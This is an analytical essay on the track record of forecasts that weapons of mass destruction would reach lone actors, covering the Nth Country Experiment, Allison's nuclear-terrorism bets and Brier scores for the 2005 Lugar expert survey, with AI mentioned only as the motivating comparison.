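# The track record of predictions that dangerous technologies would reach lone actors

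## What was predicted, and how a prediction can be judged

Since 1946, scientists, officials and writers have predicted that weapons only states could build would come within reach of individuals or small groups. The first warnings were about the atomic bomb, and later ones were about chemical and biological weapons, then cyberattacks and armed drones. Similar warnings are now made about artificial intelligence (AI), on the reasoning that a capable model might provide expertise that a would-be attacker lacks. Several of the older predictions gave dates that have now passed, so anyone can compare them with what happened. People who estimate the danger from AI have few actual cases to count, and the older predictions are the closest comparison they have.

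Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made one of the plainest statements of the general claim in *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy wrote that twentieth-century weapons had needed rare materials, secret information or large-scale programmes, whereas abuses of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were "widely within the reach of individuals or small groups" and would require only knowledge. Three years later the cosmologist Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, published the book *Our Final Century*. Rees (2003) condensed its argument in an article, *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, writing that millions of people would gain the power to cause events as bad as the worst terrorist attacks of the day, and that this would take no organised network, "just a fanatic or weirdo".

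*The Future of Violence* (2015), by Benjamin Wittes, who edits the national-security site Lawfare, and Gabriella Blum, who teaches law at Harvard, describes a world in which "anyone can attack anyone from anywhere". The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more guarded in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagined a history in which nuclear bombs had turned out to be easy to make, and asked whether some future technology might really be so destructive and so easy to use that a few people bent on destruction would make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. He left the question open, but thought it unreasonable to be at all confident that the answer is no.

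### Three claims in one

Statements like these conflate three claims: that an individual could carry out such an attack, that somebody with the ability will try, and that somebody will succeed on a large scale. A common-sense threshold for "large" is a mass-casualty attack, one that kills or injures 100 people or more.

Bostrom is unusually explicit about the step from ability to intention. He assumes that any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to cause mass destruction, whether from hatred, for revenge, through delusion or just to see what would happen. If enough people have the means, a few of them will belong to what Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual". The expected number of large attacks is the number of people able to attack, multiplied by the fraction who would try, multiplied by the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a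 million people have the means and one in a hundred thousand is willing. There will be about ten attempts, and if one attempt in fifty succeeds, the most likely outcome is no large attack.

The number of successful attempts needed to do great harm depends on the weapon. Bostrom compares two imaginary cases. In both, a semi-skilled team of five needs a year to make the weapon. If the weapon is a single small nuclear device, most cities would probably escape. If it is a biological agent, one team could kill billions with a single release, and Bostrom would expect civilisation to last only a few years.

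Wittes and Blum were quicker to infer harm from ability, writing that new capabilities make it certain that some individuals will use them for evil. Harper, in a review also titled *The Future of Violence*, agreed that this is literally true but denied that much follows from it. Harper argued that a greater capacity for harm does not translate directly into harm done, and that people's capacity to defend themselves may also grow. The objection is fair but limited. The prediction specifies no scale, so one person doing one bad thing with a drone would satisfy it.

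Each claim needs to be judged separately because different evidence bears on each. Ten years without an attack are weak evidence about ability, since people who could have attacked may not have wanted to, or the police may have stopped them. A failed plot proves intention and is some evidence against ability. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes the fullest public collection of such cases, held at START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. It contains 593 events from 1990 to 2024 in which non-state actors, nearly all with ideological motives, plotted with CBRN materials, tried to get them or used them. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, so some people do try. Together they caused 546 known deaths and injured at least 5,845 people, over 35 years and across every kind of attacker. The true totals are probably higher because dozens of attacks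 have no public count. Binder suggests that researchers may learn more about terrorists' capabilities from abandoned and failed plots than from successful attacks.

### Individuals, cells and organisations

A lone actor is one person who plans and acts without an organisation's direction or help. A small cell is two to nine people who act together outside the control of a larger organisation. An organised group is anything bigger or more formal, and a member acting alone on its orders counts as part of the group. Sources use these terms differently, which makes them harder to compare. Some definitions of lone-actor terrorism include small cells, and Joy's "individuals or small groups" does not specify a size.

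A lone actor may also be an insider, a person whose job gives lawful access to dangerous materials, skills or systems. An insider's success is poor evidence of what a member of the public could do. This matters most in biology, where sophisticated work with biological agents is extremely uncommon in Binder's data and the only cases are crimes involving insiders.

For a similar reason, a success by a large group does not confirm a prediction about individuals. An organisation can pay people, divide the work among specialists, replace members who leave and keep going for years after a failure. One person can do little of this, though a group could presumably do whatever one person can. In Binder's data, formal groups account for 64.4 percent of events, individuals for 14.2 percent and small cells for 7.8 percent, with the rest unknown. Ackerman and Pinson (2014), in *An Army of One*, found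 that lone actors' plots had been cruder, smaller and less frequent than those of formal terrorist organisations. They still judged lone actors a genuine threat, at least as a source of mass disruption. They also found that lone actors and small cells largely fit their ambitions to their capabilities, so the shortage of failed large-scale plots by individuals may partly reflect how few individuals attempted them. START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors* reports that Pinson summarised the general finding at a research meeting by saying that such people "hardly demonstrate the behavior of the super-empowered individual of our nightmares".

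### From forecast to verdict

Resolution means deciding, by criteria fixed beforehand, whether a prediction came true. This is easy only if the forecaster named an event and a date, as Rees did when he bet $1,000 on a biological catastrophe by 2020. The physicist Robert Park's review *End of the world?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes Rees's more famous estimate that the odds are "no better than fifty-fifty" that present civilisation survives the century. That estimate is harder to use because, although it has a date, it covers accidents and natural disasters along with attacks. Turney (2003), in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, called it "pretty much guesswork". Some predictions are worded so that they cannot be resolved at all. Wittes and Blum (2015), in *Wall Street Journal Essay Adapted from "The Future of Violence"*, imagined an assassin's robot spider and a graduate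 student who revives an extinct virus, and called these scenarios "neither especially improbable nor particularly futuristic", a claim that no event or absence of events could show to be wrong.

A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. Individuals account for about 84 of Binder's 593 events, or between two and three a year. This figure depends heavily on which cases count as comparable, and the 84 include plots that never got beyond planning. There were only 28 biological attacks and attempted attacks by attackers of every kind, and all those since 2011 have involved toxins. The rate has also changed over time, with events peaking in the 1990s and mostly declining since about 2000. The last year with more than ten was 2017.

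A low base rate does not refute Joy and Rees, because they predicted that technology would make the old frequencies obsolete. The economist Robin Hanson, replying to Bostrom's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* on his blog Overcoming Bias, argued that if guns, germs, planes and computers were steadily letting smaller groups do more damage, a data series should show the trend. He had not yet seen one for any of these harms. His request for data is reasonable when someone claims the trend is already under way, but it has less force against a forecast of a sudden break.

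Where forecasters state probabilities, it is possible to grade them. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur: of all the things to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 20 percent, about one in five happens. The usual grade is the Brier score, after the US Weather Bureau meteorologist Glenn Brier. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was trying to settle a quarrel of more than fifty years over how to mark weather forecasts. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives the common form:

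$$B = \frac{(p_1 - x_1)^2 + (p_2 - x_2)^2 + \dots + (p_N - x_N)^2}{N}$$

Here *B* is the score, *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to each event, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

Suppose that every January for ten years three people estimate the chance of a certain kind of attack in the coming year, and that the attack happens once. Anna says 10 percent every time. Nine of her squared errors are 0.01 and one is 0.81, so her Brier score, which is the average, is 0.09. Ben says 70 percent every time and scores 0.45. Clara says zero every time and scores 0.10. Lower scores are better, and Ben's is much the worst because he is badly calibrated. But Clara's is only 0.01 worse than Anna's, even though she ruled out the one attack that occurred. When events are rare, people who always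 say "never" can get good Brier scores, so it helps to look separately at the consequences of the attack they missed.

Most of the famous predictions contain no probabilities at all, and for them a verdict in words has to do. Four are enough:

- *Held*: a lone actor or small cell did what the forecaster predicted, on the predicted scale and before any deadline.
- *Held for groups only*: an organised group did it, and no lone actor or small cell has.
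- *Failed by its deadline*: the date passed without the event.
- *Cannot be scored*: the wording is too vague to test, or there is no deadline, or the deadline is still to come, and nothing has yet happened that would settle the matter.

A prediction with no date can come true at any time but can never be proved wrong. The statements of Joy and of Wittes and Blum cannot be scored as general forecasts. Bostrom offered a hypothesis about what would happen if certain technology appeared, not a forecast. Narrower predictions about particular weapons are easier to test.

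### The executives' poll of 2003

A poll from November 2003 illustrates the method, although it concerned terrorism in general rather than lone actors. According to *Bombs and Ballots* (Rothkopf, 2003), those polled were attending a CNBC event for over 200 senior executives from companies and government, and many specialised in security. Nearly three in four said a major terrorist attack in the United States was likely by the end of 2004. About as many expected it to exceed the attacks of September 11, 2001, and thought it "might well involve weapons of mass destruction".

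No such attack came by the deadline, so the prediction failed. The part about weapons of mass destruction cannot be scored on its own, because "might well" is consistent with any outcome.

This should count against the executives less than it first seems. When three-quarters of a group call an event likely, each of them might mean a probability of only 55 percent, so their answers don't amount to a forecast of 75 percent. The survey of experts that US Senator Richard Lugar published in 2005 is more useful because it asked for percentages. Also, even an event with a true probability of 70 percent fails to happen three times in ten.

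The same problem arises with a larger claim of expert error. In 2006, the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked 116 foreign-policy experts how likely an attack on the scale of September 11 was in the United States by the end of 2011. Seventy percent called it likely and 9 percent certain. The political scientist John Mueller counted all 79 percent as wrong in *New Year Brings Good News on Terrorism* (The National Interest, 2012). When the security writer Bruce Schneier repeated this in *Collecting Expert Predictions about Terrorist Attacks* (2012), a reader objected that the outcome had contradicted only the 9 percent who were certain. The reader was strictly right, but repeated misses are stronger evidence of error than a single one. If both groups had meant a 70 percent chance, and that had been correct each time, the chance of seeing neither attack would have been 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, assuming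 the two periods were independent. That is good reason to think they had set their estimates too high, but not proof.

### Forgotten alarms and failed reassurances

After the 2004 election, some terrorism experts told the reporter Siobhan Gorman that the months to come might be more dangerous than the months before. A forecaster who keeps moving the date in this way can never be shown wrong, and few people go back to check. Mueller cites the journalist Dan Gardner on the incentive to predict disaster, which is that a forecaster who is right looks like a seer and nobody remembers the forecasts that fail. Michael Sheehan, a former deputy director for counterterrorism in New York City, made the same complaint about officials, none of whom wants to appear soft on terrorism.

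Cautious forecasts get less attention from the start. In 2004 Russell Seitz suggested that the September 11 attacks might have been so surprising that their success prevented a repetition. According to The National Interest, such views were rare at the time, and most experts dismissed or never considered them. People therefore remember the alarms that came true and forget the false ones and the dissenters, which makes the alarmists' record look better than it is. Mueller's collection of predictions may have the opposite bias, since its purpose was to show that experts had exaggerated.

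Sceptical predictions need the same scrutiny, because they can also be wrong. Tickell (2003), in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, expected many readers to be sceptical of Rees's book because earlier predictions of apocalypse had failed. That argument relies on base rates, which are a weaker guide when the technology is new. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Bostrom recounts that the physicist Leo Szilard, annoyed by a report of the speech, went for a walk and conceived the nuclear chain reaction, twelve years before the first atomic bombs exploded.

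Experts can also be alarmed about one danger while being complacent about another. Stover (2011), in *CBRN Terrorism Obsession Prior to 9/11*, quotes the terrorism scholar Andrew Silke, who thought that researchers' biggest oversight before September 2001 was failing to see the importance of al-Qaeda, and that their second biggest was an obsession with weapons of mass destruction at the expense of "more mundane tactics". Stover reviewed the research, policies and intelligence priorities of the period and found that the obsession was largely rhetorical. Whether Silke or Stover is right, the attack that killed almost 3,000 people used hijacked airliners, and most specialists had warned about something else or had not warned at all.

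## The home-made atomic bomb, predicted since 1946

The nuclear prediction is the oldest, and it was first about smuggling a bomb rather than making one. In a closed hearing soon after the Second World War, senators asked J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, whether three or four men could bring the parts of one into New York and blow up the city. "Of course it could be done, and people could destroy New York," he replied (Bird and Sherwin, 2001, *A Fair Foreign Policy Is the Best Defense*). When a senator asked how anyone could find a bomb hidden in a crate, Oppenheimer said with a screwdriver, meaning that someone would have to open the crate.

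Bird and Sherwin date the exchange to the spring of 1946, and the Belfer Center's *The Armageddon Test* gives the same year. But Air & Space Magazine's *Block That Bomb* places the screwdriver remark in a Senate committee hearing on December 5, 1945, and quotes it at length. The usual story may therefore combine answers from two occasions.

Oppenheimer gave neither a date nor a probability, so the verdict on his forecast is *cannot be scored*. It also had little to do with individuals. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and people imagined a hostile state building one and sending a few agents to smuggle it in. Writing that year in the book *One World or None*, the physicist Edward Condon thought saboteurs might plant bombs across the country before a third world war began. Time's *World War III Preview* compared these bombs to "hidden volcanoes". When the Truman administration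 had experts study the danger in 1950, it was thinking of the Soviet Union.

### The Nth Country Experiment

For the next twenty years, US officials worried mainly about more governments getting the bomb. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and analysts called the unknown next one the "Nth country". In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, began an experiment to find out how much of designing a bomb depended on secrets. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes declassified documents, has collected the experiment's surviving papers.

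The laboratory chose two physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates and had no background in weapons. A third, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year for a regular job at the laboratory. Their task was to design a bomb with a "militarily significant" yield, meaning that a few such bombs would give a small nation more influence abroad. They could read anything in the open literature and ask for unclassified computing and technical help. They had to avoid secret information, and they could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because the members' facial expressions might have given them hints.

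So the physicists lacked weapons experience, the laboratory's own design software, and any colleague who could tell them when they were going wrong. But unlike the wartime scientists, they knew that a bomb could work and had twenty years of published research to draw on. The laboratory expected the job to take one year, but the physicists, working part-time, took three.

Nobody built the bomb, and the "test" in April 1967 was hypothetical, so everything known about the result comes from calculations and recollections. Dobson remembered that after the last briefing at Livermore, a senior weapons designer, James Frank, took them aside and said that the device, if built, would have gone off with "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Two reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, were more skeptical. Government censors have blacked out most of their critique, but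 in the legible parts they wrote that the laboratory's own calculations disagreed with two of the physicists' figures, and that "confidence in the expected yield is unwarranted".

Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, concluded from these fragments in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012) that there was no evidence the design would have worked. His admitted hunch was an explosion of a few kilotons at most. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) also treats the outcome as undetermined. The papers that the National Security Archive published in 2025 slightly favor the view that the design would have worked. In introducing the briefings, Frank listed the experiment's success as one of only two facts about it that were not secret, and a State Department notice called the design "workable". But Frank had edited the experiment's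 report, and the official who wrote the notice was relying on a briefing. On this evidence, the three physicists probably produced a design that would have exploded, but they could not have known how well.

Even with a perfect design, most of the work would have remained. Wellerstein points out that somebody would still have had to produce the nuclear material, manufacture the parts and assemble them without dying. The report assumed that a government with laboratories and factories would build the bomb. It estimated that the plant to produce the material would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, in 1960s dollars, and would need several hundred staff.

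Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done as well, because these three ranked in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. He thought that even stolen blueprints would convey far less than a working understanding. This is a point about tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and cannot get from written instructions. Home-made designs by the students John Aristotle Phillips and Dimitri Rotow caused a stir in the 1970s and met the same objection, that nobody could be confident they would work.

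### Theodore Taylor and the lone bomb-maker

The claim that one person could make an atomic bomb reached a wide public through *The Curve of Binding Energy* (McPhee, 1974), a journalist's profile of the physicist Theodore Taylor. At the Los Alamos laboratory, Taylor had designed both the lightest fission bomb of its time and the most powerful. McPhee reported that opinion was divided on how few people could build a bomb, but that some physicists with weapons experience thought it could be "done by one person, working alone", with material stolen from private industry.

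Taylor toured American nuclear sites with McPhee to show him how easy the theft would be. According to *Bombs in Gilead?*, Time's review of the book, they saw unguarded trucks carrying weapons-grade uranium along country highways. Taylor expected the danger to grow with the nuclear power industry. He predicted that there would soon be hundreds of kilograms of weapons-grade material for every kilogram that existed then.

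Taylor was less definite about when the bombs would come. At one point he thought it was already too late to stop every home-made bomb, and that there would be "a few bombs, here and there, now and then". At another he thought it would be too late "in another ten or fifteen years", or by the late 1980s. Both statements give a deadline for prevention but no date for the first bomb, so his forecast cannot be scored either.

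The most testable forecast in the book came from one of the unnamed chemists, physicists and engineers McPhee quoted, who expected a nuclear explosion with heavy loss of life "once every four or five years". The forecast had no deadline, but at that rate there would have been ten or more such explosions by 2026, and there have been none.

Taylor was in a minority even then. McPhee noted that most people in the nuclear world saw little to worry about, because they thought a bomb-maker would have to repeat the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that had employed many of the world's best physicists. Time reported the narrower objection that one man could make a bomb, but "that man would have to be a Ted Taylor". Taylor disagreed, and said it took little more than the ability to read and use tools.

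Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at the RAND Corporation, reported a range of expert opinion in a speech, *The Potential for Nuclear Terrorism* (Jenkins, 1977). A former weapons designer thought that a few people, "possibly one person working alone", could design and build a crude bomb within several weeks. Another expert estimated that it would take three or four people three to six months. A scientist advising the National Council of Churches said that no single person could do it and that it would take "at least six persons, highly skilled in very different technologies". In The Washington Times (2007), Jenkins described the split as one between people who designed bombs and people who built them. The designers tended to think that terrorists could probably make a crude bomb, because the principles were well known by then, while the builders were sceptical because they knew how much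 of the work was not on paper.

Each side was generalising from the part of the job it knew, and no attempt ever settled the argument. The Nth Country Experiment partly supports the builders. Able physicists spent three years on the design alone, which makes "several weeks" look short, even if they worked part-time and chose a harder task than a crude bomb. The experiment also supports the designers' view that secrecy was no longer much of a barrier to anyone with the right training.

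Jenkins had no expertise in weapons design, and he thought both sides were neglecting motive. In 1975 he gave a paper, "Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?", at a conference in Los Alamos. His answer, as he put it two years later, was that "terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead". Mass killing might disgust their supporters and provoke a response that destroyed them, while a hoax or a token attack on a nuclear plant would frighten the public with much less risk to the terrorists.

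The record at that date supported his view. The US government had logged 288 threats and violent incidents at nuclear facilities between 1969 and 1975. Of these, 240 were bomb threats, and the only known casualty was a night watchman wounded by a fleeing intruder. Jenkins knew of no criminal or terrorist group that had ever tried to get material for a bomb.

Jenkins thought that a few mentally disturbed individuals might well use a nuclear weapon if they had one, but that they were the least able of all potential nuclear terrorists to acquire it. If he was right, the same person is seldom both willing and able to carry out such an attack. Bostrom's calculation, which multiplies the number of capable people by the fraction of the population willing to attack, would then give too high a number.

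Jenkins called himself a "prudent agnostic" on whether the attack would come, and he favoured heavy security. By 2007 he thought that terrorists' restraint had been eroding since the 1980s and that the attacks of September 11, 2001 had made much worse scenarios believable. But he also noted that there had been no nuclear terrorism so far.

### Fissile material

A lone bomb-maker could learn physics in a library and buy tools in a shop, but would have to steal the fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Neither can be mined in usable form. Governments make them in reactors and enrichment plants, at costs like those the Livermore report estimated. Jenkins called obtaining the material the principal impediment in 1977, and the National Security Archive still considered it the most significant barrier in 2025. No individual is publicly known to have overcome it.

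The obstacle is therefore fissile material, which is held in a limited number of places and which governments can count, guard and remove. Better instructions do not create more of it. A forecast about what a clever individual could do therefore depends largely on how well other people secure their stocks.

Governments have not always guarded their nuclear weapons and materials well. Jenkins's list for 1969 to 1975 includes a minute amount of plutonium that someone, possibly an employee, took from an American facility. The greatest alarm came with the collapse of the Soviet Union, when some 22,000 tactical nuclear weapons were spread across 14 of the new states. In December 1991 Dick Cheney, then US secretary of defense, estimated that even if the Soviets kept control of 99 percent of their weapons, as many as 250 could go astray. According to *Nuclear Terrorism* (Allison, 2018), a review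 of what governments had done about the danger, nobody had found any of these weapons loose a quarter of a century later.

Nuclear materials have leaked, though whole weapons have not. The Belfer Center's *Revitalizing Nuclear Security in an Era of Uncertainty*, a Harvard assessment of conditions up to 2018, notes repeated seizures of stolen plutonium and highly enriched uranium, though none since 2011. Seizures don't show how much more material was taken unnoticed, and the Belfer Center thought the public facts about the older cases gave little confidence that the leaks had stopped. A fall in seizures could mean fewer thefts or less successful policing. But there is no public evidence that a lone actor or a terrorist group has ever held enough material for a bomb.

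Over the same period, the number of countries with weapons-usable material fell from 52 in 1991 to 38 in 2009 and 24 by 2016, by Allison's count. More than fifty civilian research reactors have closed or switched to fuel that can't be used in a weapon. Taylor had feared that the number of countries would rise. He was closer to right about the quantity of material. By Allison's figures, Japan alone had accumulated enough plutonium for 1,300 weapons.

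### Allison's bets

The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison has made the best-known dated forecasts of nuclear terrorism. In 1995 he wrote that without "a determined program of action" there was "every reason to anticipate acts of nuclear terrorism" on American targets by the end of the decade. In his 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism: The Ultimate Preventable Catastrophe* he judged that "on the current path, a nuclear terrorist attack on America" within ten years was "more likely than not".

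Allison then bet colleagues $51 to their $49 that an act of nuclear terrorism would occur before December 31, 2014, and he lost. In his 2018 article, he recalled the forecast as being about an attack anywhere in the world, which would be easier to fulfill than one about America, but neither version came true. The verdict is *failed by its deadline*.

Allison was glad to lose the money but did not accept that his estimate was wrong. He compared it to a coin with a 51 percent chance of landing heads. One toss that lands tails is almost no evidence about the coin, and he thought it would take a lifetime of quiet decades to refute him statistically. The point is correct, but it also means that the forecast could hardly be proved wrong within the career of anyone who acted on it. A colleague who had put the chance at 5 percent would have been just as hard to refute and would have scored better.

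Allison did not derive the number from a model. Reviewers of the manuscript had told him that people in Washington would want to know how likely an attack was now, so he offered his best judgement. In 2018 he wrote that the central point was not whether the odds were 51 percent or 15 percent, because the consequences would be so terrible and the precautions cost so little. He also admitted that he might have "slipped from analysis to advocacy". The difference matters a great deal to anyone checking whether experts can forecast such attacks, though he may be right that it is unimportant to a government deciding whether to lock up uranium.

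Allison's main question was whether the world had avoided a nuclear terrorist attack since 2004 through luck or by reducing the risk. He believed that prevention had helped a lot. American forces had killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders and destroyed its camps, and governments had secured or removed nuclear material in many countries. He weighed this against North Korea's growing arsenal, Pakistan's small battlefield nuclear weapons, the spread of technical knowledge, and the end of most American cooperation with Russia after 2014. He judged that the danger had grown faster than the efforts to prevent it. "My gut tells me", he wrote, that the chance of a successful attack somewhere in the world before the end of 2024 was again better than even, at 51 percent or higher.

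That date also passed without an attack, so the second forecast *failed by its deadline* too. If the chance of an attack had really been 51 percent in each decade, there would still have been about a one-in-four chance of two decades without one.

Even if Allison's prediction had come true, it would have been little evidence about lone actors, because he was writing about terrorist organisations. He named organisational capability as their main weakness. He noted that al-Qaeda's advances in bomb-making seemed to trace back to one man, and that the planner of the September 11 attacks had few equals. If well-funded groups were so short of skilled people, someone working alone would be worse off.

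### Prevention or improbability

John Mueller, a political scientist who collected failed terrorism forecasts, believes that the danger was always small. He notes that no attack has followed the warnings, which run from Oppenheimer through Taylor to Allison, and suggests that terrorist groups briefly considered the possible routes to a bomb and concluded that an enormous effort would probably fail. As part of his evidence, cited by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he reports that al-Qaeda allegedly set aside only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction, most of it for chemical weapons, and that its leader Ayman al-Zawahiri called the project "wasted time and effort". The American analysts Peter Zimmerman and Jeffrey Lewis estimated in 2006 that a terrorist bomb project with a hired team would cost about $5.4 million, over a thousand times al-Qaeda's alleged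 budget.

But George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, wrote that al-Qaeda's leaders "desperately want" a nuclear attack. An organisation's spending is generally a better guide to its priorities than its leaders' hopes. However, the budget figure is an allegation about one group. That group dropped the idea while American forces were hunting it and might have persisted otherwise, so Allison would presumably count this as a case of prevention.

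Both accounts predict that no bomb goes off, so the absence of an attack cannot decide between them. If prevention is the main reason there has been no attack, there should be traces of interrupted attempts, such as arrests of people who had both the material and a plan to use it. The foiled plots Allison mentions, like the attempts to bomb an airliner in 2009 and Times Square, did not involve nuclear weapons. The closest his article comes to a nuclear case is surveillance footage of a Belgian nuclear research facility, which police found in the possession of Islamic State agents involved in the attacks of 2015. The footage is suggestive, as he says, but it does not show that they were close to having a bomb. Intelligence agencies may know of cases they have never published.

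Two periods of poor security also support Mueller's position. In the early 1970s, uranium travelled in unguarded trucks, yet Jenkins found no sign that any terrorist had tried to take it, and strong defences cannot explain this lack of known attempts. After 1991, thieves did obtain fissile material, but still no terrorist bomb followed. However, terrorists in the 1970s were more reluctant than al-Qaeda to kill on a large scale, so their restraint is weak evidence about later groups.

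Allison's strongest example is Ukraine. In 2010 it had enough weapons material for 15 bombs, at sites that included Sevastopol in Crimea and the city of Kharkov. It had given up all of this material by 2012, under pressure from the Nuclear Security Summits that President Obama started in 2010. Two years later Russia seized Crimea, and armed groups occupied government buildings in the east. Without the removal, some of the material could easily have fallen into the wrong hands. Whoever obtained it would still have had to build a weapon and use it, and could have failed at either step.

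On this evidence, prevention probably reduced the chance of theft, but there is no evidence that an attack would otherwise have been more likely than not. If the danger had been that large, efforts to reduce it should have interrupted more plots than anyone has reported.

A warning can also prevent what it predicts. Allison's book came out during a presidential election in which both candidates called nuclear terrorism the most serious threat to national security. Obama had read it as a young senator, and as president he brought leaders from more than 50 countries to the summits. If the book contributed to this, it did some good, and the forecast may have failed partly because people believed it. That is a sound defence of giving the warning, but it doesn't show that the estimate was accurate, because there would also have been no attack if the danger had always been negligible.

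Allison's forecast in the book applied only "on the current path", without significant new precautions. By his own account, the precautions taken were extraordinary, so strictly the forecast was never tested. His bets, as he describes them, had no such condition, and neither did his figure for 2024, which he gave already knowing about the precautions.

A forecaster can avoid the problem by giving two probabilities in advance, one with preventive action and one without. Allison came close to this with an illustration he credited to the investor Warren Buffett. If the chance of an attack is 10 percent a year, an attack within 50 years is 99.5 percent likely. If precautions cut the annual chance to 1 percent, the chance of getting through 50 years without an attack is 60.5 percent. An attack can therefore be nearly inevitable without precautions and still be preventable. Both annual figures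 are assumptions, though, and Allison and Mueller disagree about which was closer to the truth before anyone acted.

Governments relaxed their efforts after 2016, which makes the years since a rough test of Allison's views. The summits ended that year. By 2018, the Belfer Center found, high-level attention had largely faded and funding for some American nuclear security programmes had fallen to its lowest since they began in the 1990s. In May 2018 the United States withdrew from the agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme, which Allison had counted among the main safeguards. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, international inspectors could no longer verify where the country's highly enriched uranium was. As of December 2026 no terrorist has set off a nuclear weapon. The test is weak, because countries that had given up their material did not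 get it back, and both al-Qaeda and Islamic State had suffered heavy defeats. The absence of an attack is compatible with Allison's view that earlier precautions worked, but it fits less well with his estimate that, even after those precautions, an attack was more likely than not.

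## The 2005 Lugar survey: expert probabilities with a deadline

Graham Allison was also one of 85 experts who estimated the probability of these dangers for Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Lugar had co-written the 1991 law that funded US help for former Soviet states to secure and destroy their weapons. Unlike most of the famous predictions, those in his survey include a described event, a deadline and a percentage.

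Lugar (2005) sent questions to 132 people in late 2004 and early 2005 for *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, hoping for at least 50 replies. He chose experts "whose opinions I value and respect", left out serving officials, and tried to include both the political right and left. Those who replied included former CIA director James Woolsey and former defense secretary William Cohen. Lugar warned that the survey was not a scientific poll.

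Lugar's questions covered terrorists of every kind and, in the nuclear case, governments as well. His introduction mentions "small, disaffected groups", but he did not ask specifically about lone actors. The survey therefore mainly tests how well specialists estimate such risks.

### The questions and the answers

Respondents estimated the chance of four kinds of attack over the next five and ten years. The nuclear question was about "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world", whoever was responsible. The biological question was about a "major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities", and the chemical question had almost the same wording. The radiological question was about terrorists using a dirty bomb (an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material) in an attack that "affects a major portion of a city".

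The average ten-year estimates were 29.2 percent for a nuclear attack, 32.6 percent for a biological one, 30.5 percent for a chemical one and about 40 percent for a radiological one. The medians, or middle answers, were 20, 20, 15 and 40 percent, in the same order. The first three averages are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers, which raise an average more than a median. For example, without the four people who put the chance of a nuclear attack at 100 percent, the nuclear average would have been about 25 percent. The radiological answers were more balanced, with nine people at or below 3 percent and nine at or above 80, so the average and median were about the same.

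The median is a better guide than the average to what a typical respondent thought, but there was no consensus. In *Framing the Questions*, Scouras notes that the ten-year nuclear answers ran from 0 to 100 percent, with a standard deviation of about 26 points, and that most of the experts must therefore have been wrong. An unusual number of answers also fell between 50 and 59 percent. In *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 2024 review from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Booker, Baxter and Scouras suggest that many of these people answered exactly 50. Anyone who did so because they had no idea would have raised the average without thinking an attack likely.

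### Whether the attacks happened

The ten-year forecast period ended between late 2014 and mid-2015, depending on when each expert replied. By then, nobody had attacked with a nuclear weapon, no terrorist had killed large numbers of people with a biological weapon, and no dirty bomb had contaminated a major part of a city.

The chemical question is harder to resolve. In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States and its allies blamed the Syrian government, which denied responsibility. Lugar had asked about a terrorist attack, so an attack by a state does not count and the answer is again no. The answer would be yes if he had worded the question like the nuclear one.

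This difference is easy to miss because Lugar's summary refers to "a WMD attack against a city or other target somewhere in the world", which describes Ghouta well. Booker and colleagues' statement that nearly twenty years passed without CBRN events is true only of the attacks described in the questions. Lugar also did not define "numerous fatalities". Insurgents in Iraq blew up trucks carrying chlorine in 2007, but the explosions caused most of the deaths, so it is doubtful that these attacks qualify.

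For an event that did not happen, the Brier score is the forecast squared, so the average nuclear estimate scores 0.292², or 0.085.

| Ten-year question | Average forecast | Median forecast | Brier score, average | Brier score, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 29.2% | 20% | 0.085 | 0.040 |
| Biological | 32.6% | 20% | 0.106 | 0.040 |
| Radiological | 39.8% | 40% | 0.158 | 0.160 |
| Chemical, as worded | 30.5% | 15% | 0.093 | 0.023 |
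| **All four, as worded** | | | **0.111** | **0.066** |
| Chemical, if Ghouta counts | 30.5% | 15% | 0.483 | 0.723 |
| **All four, if Ghouta counts** | | | **0.208** | **0.241** |

Answering 50 percent to every question would score 0.25, and the experts did better than that whether or not Ghouta is included. The medians score better than the averages without Ghouta and worse with it. Because one event reverses the order, the scores are a poor basis for choosing between medians and averages.

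The average forecast also scores better than the experts did individually on average, because averaging cancels out some of their errors. The mean of their individual scores equals the square of the average forecast plus the variance of their answers. On the nuclear question this is 0.085 + 0.068, or about 0.15, nearly twice the score of the average forecast.

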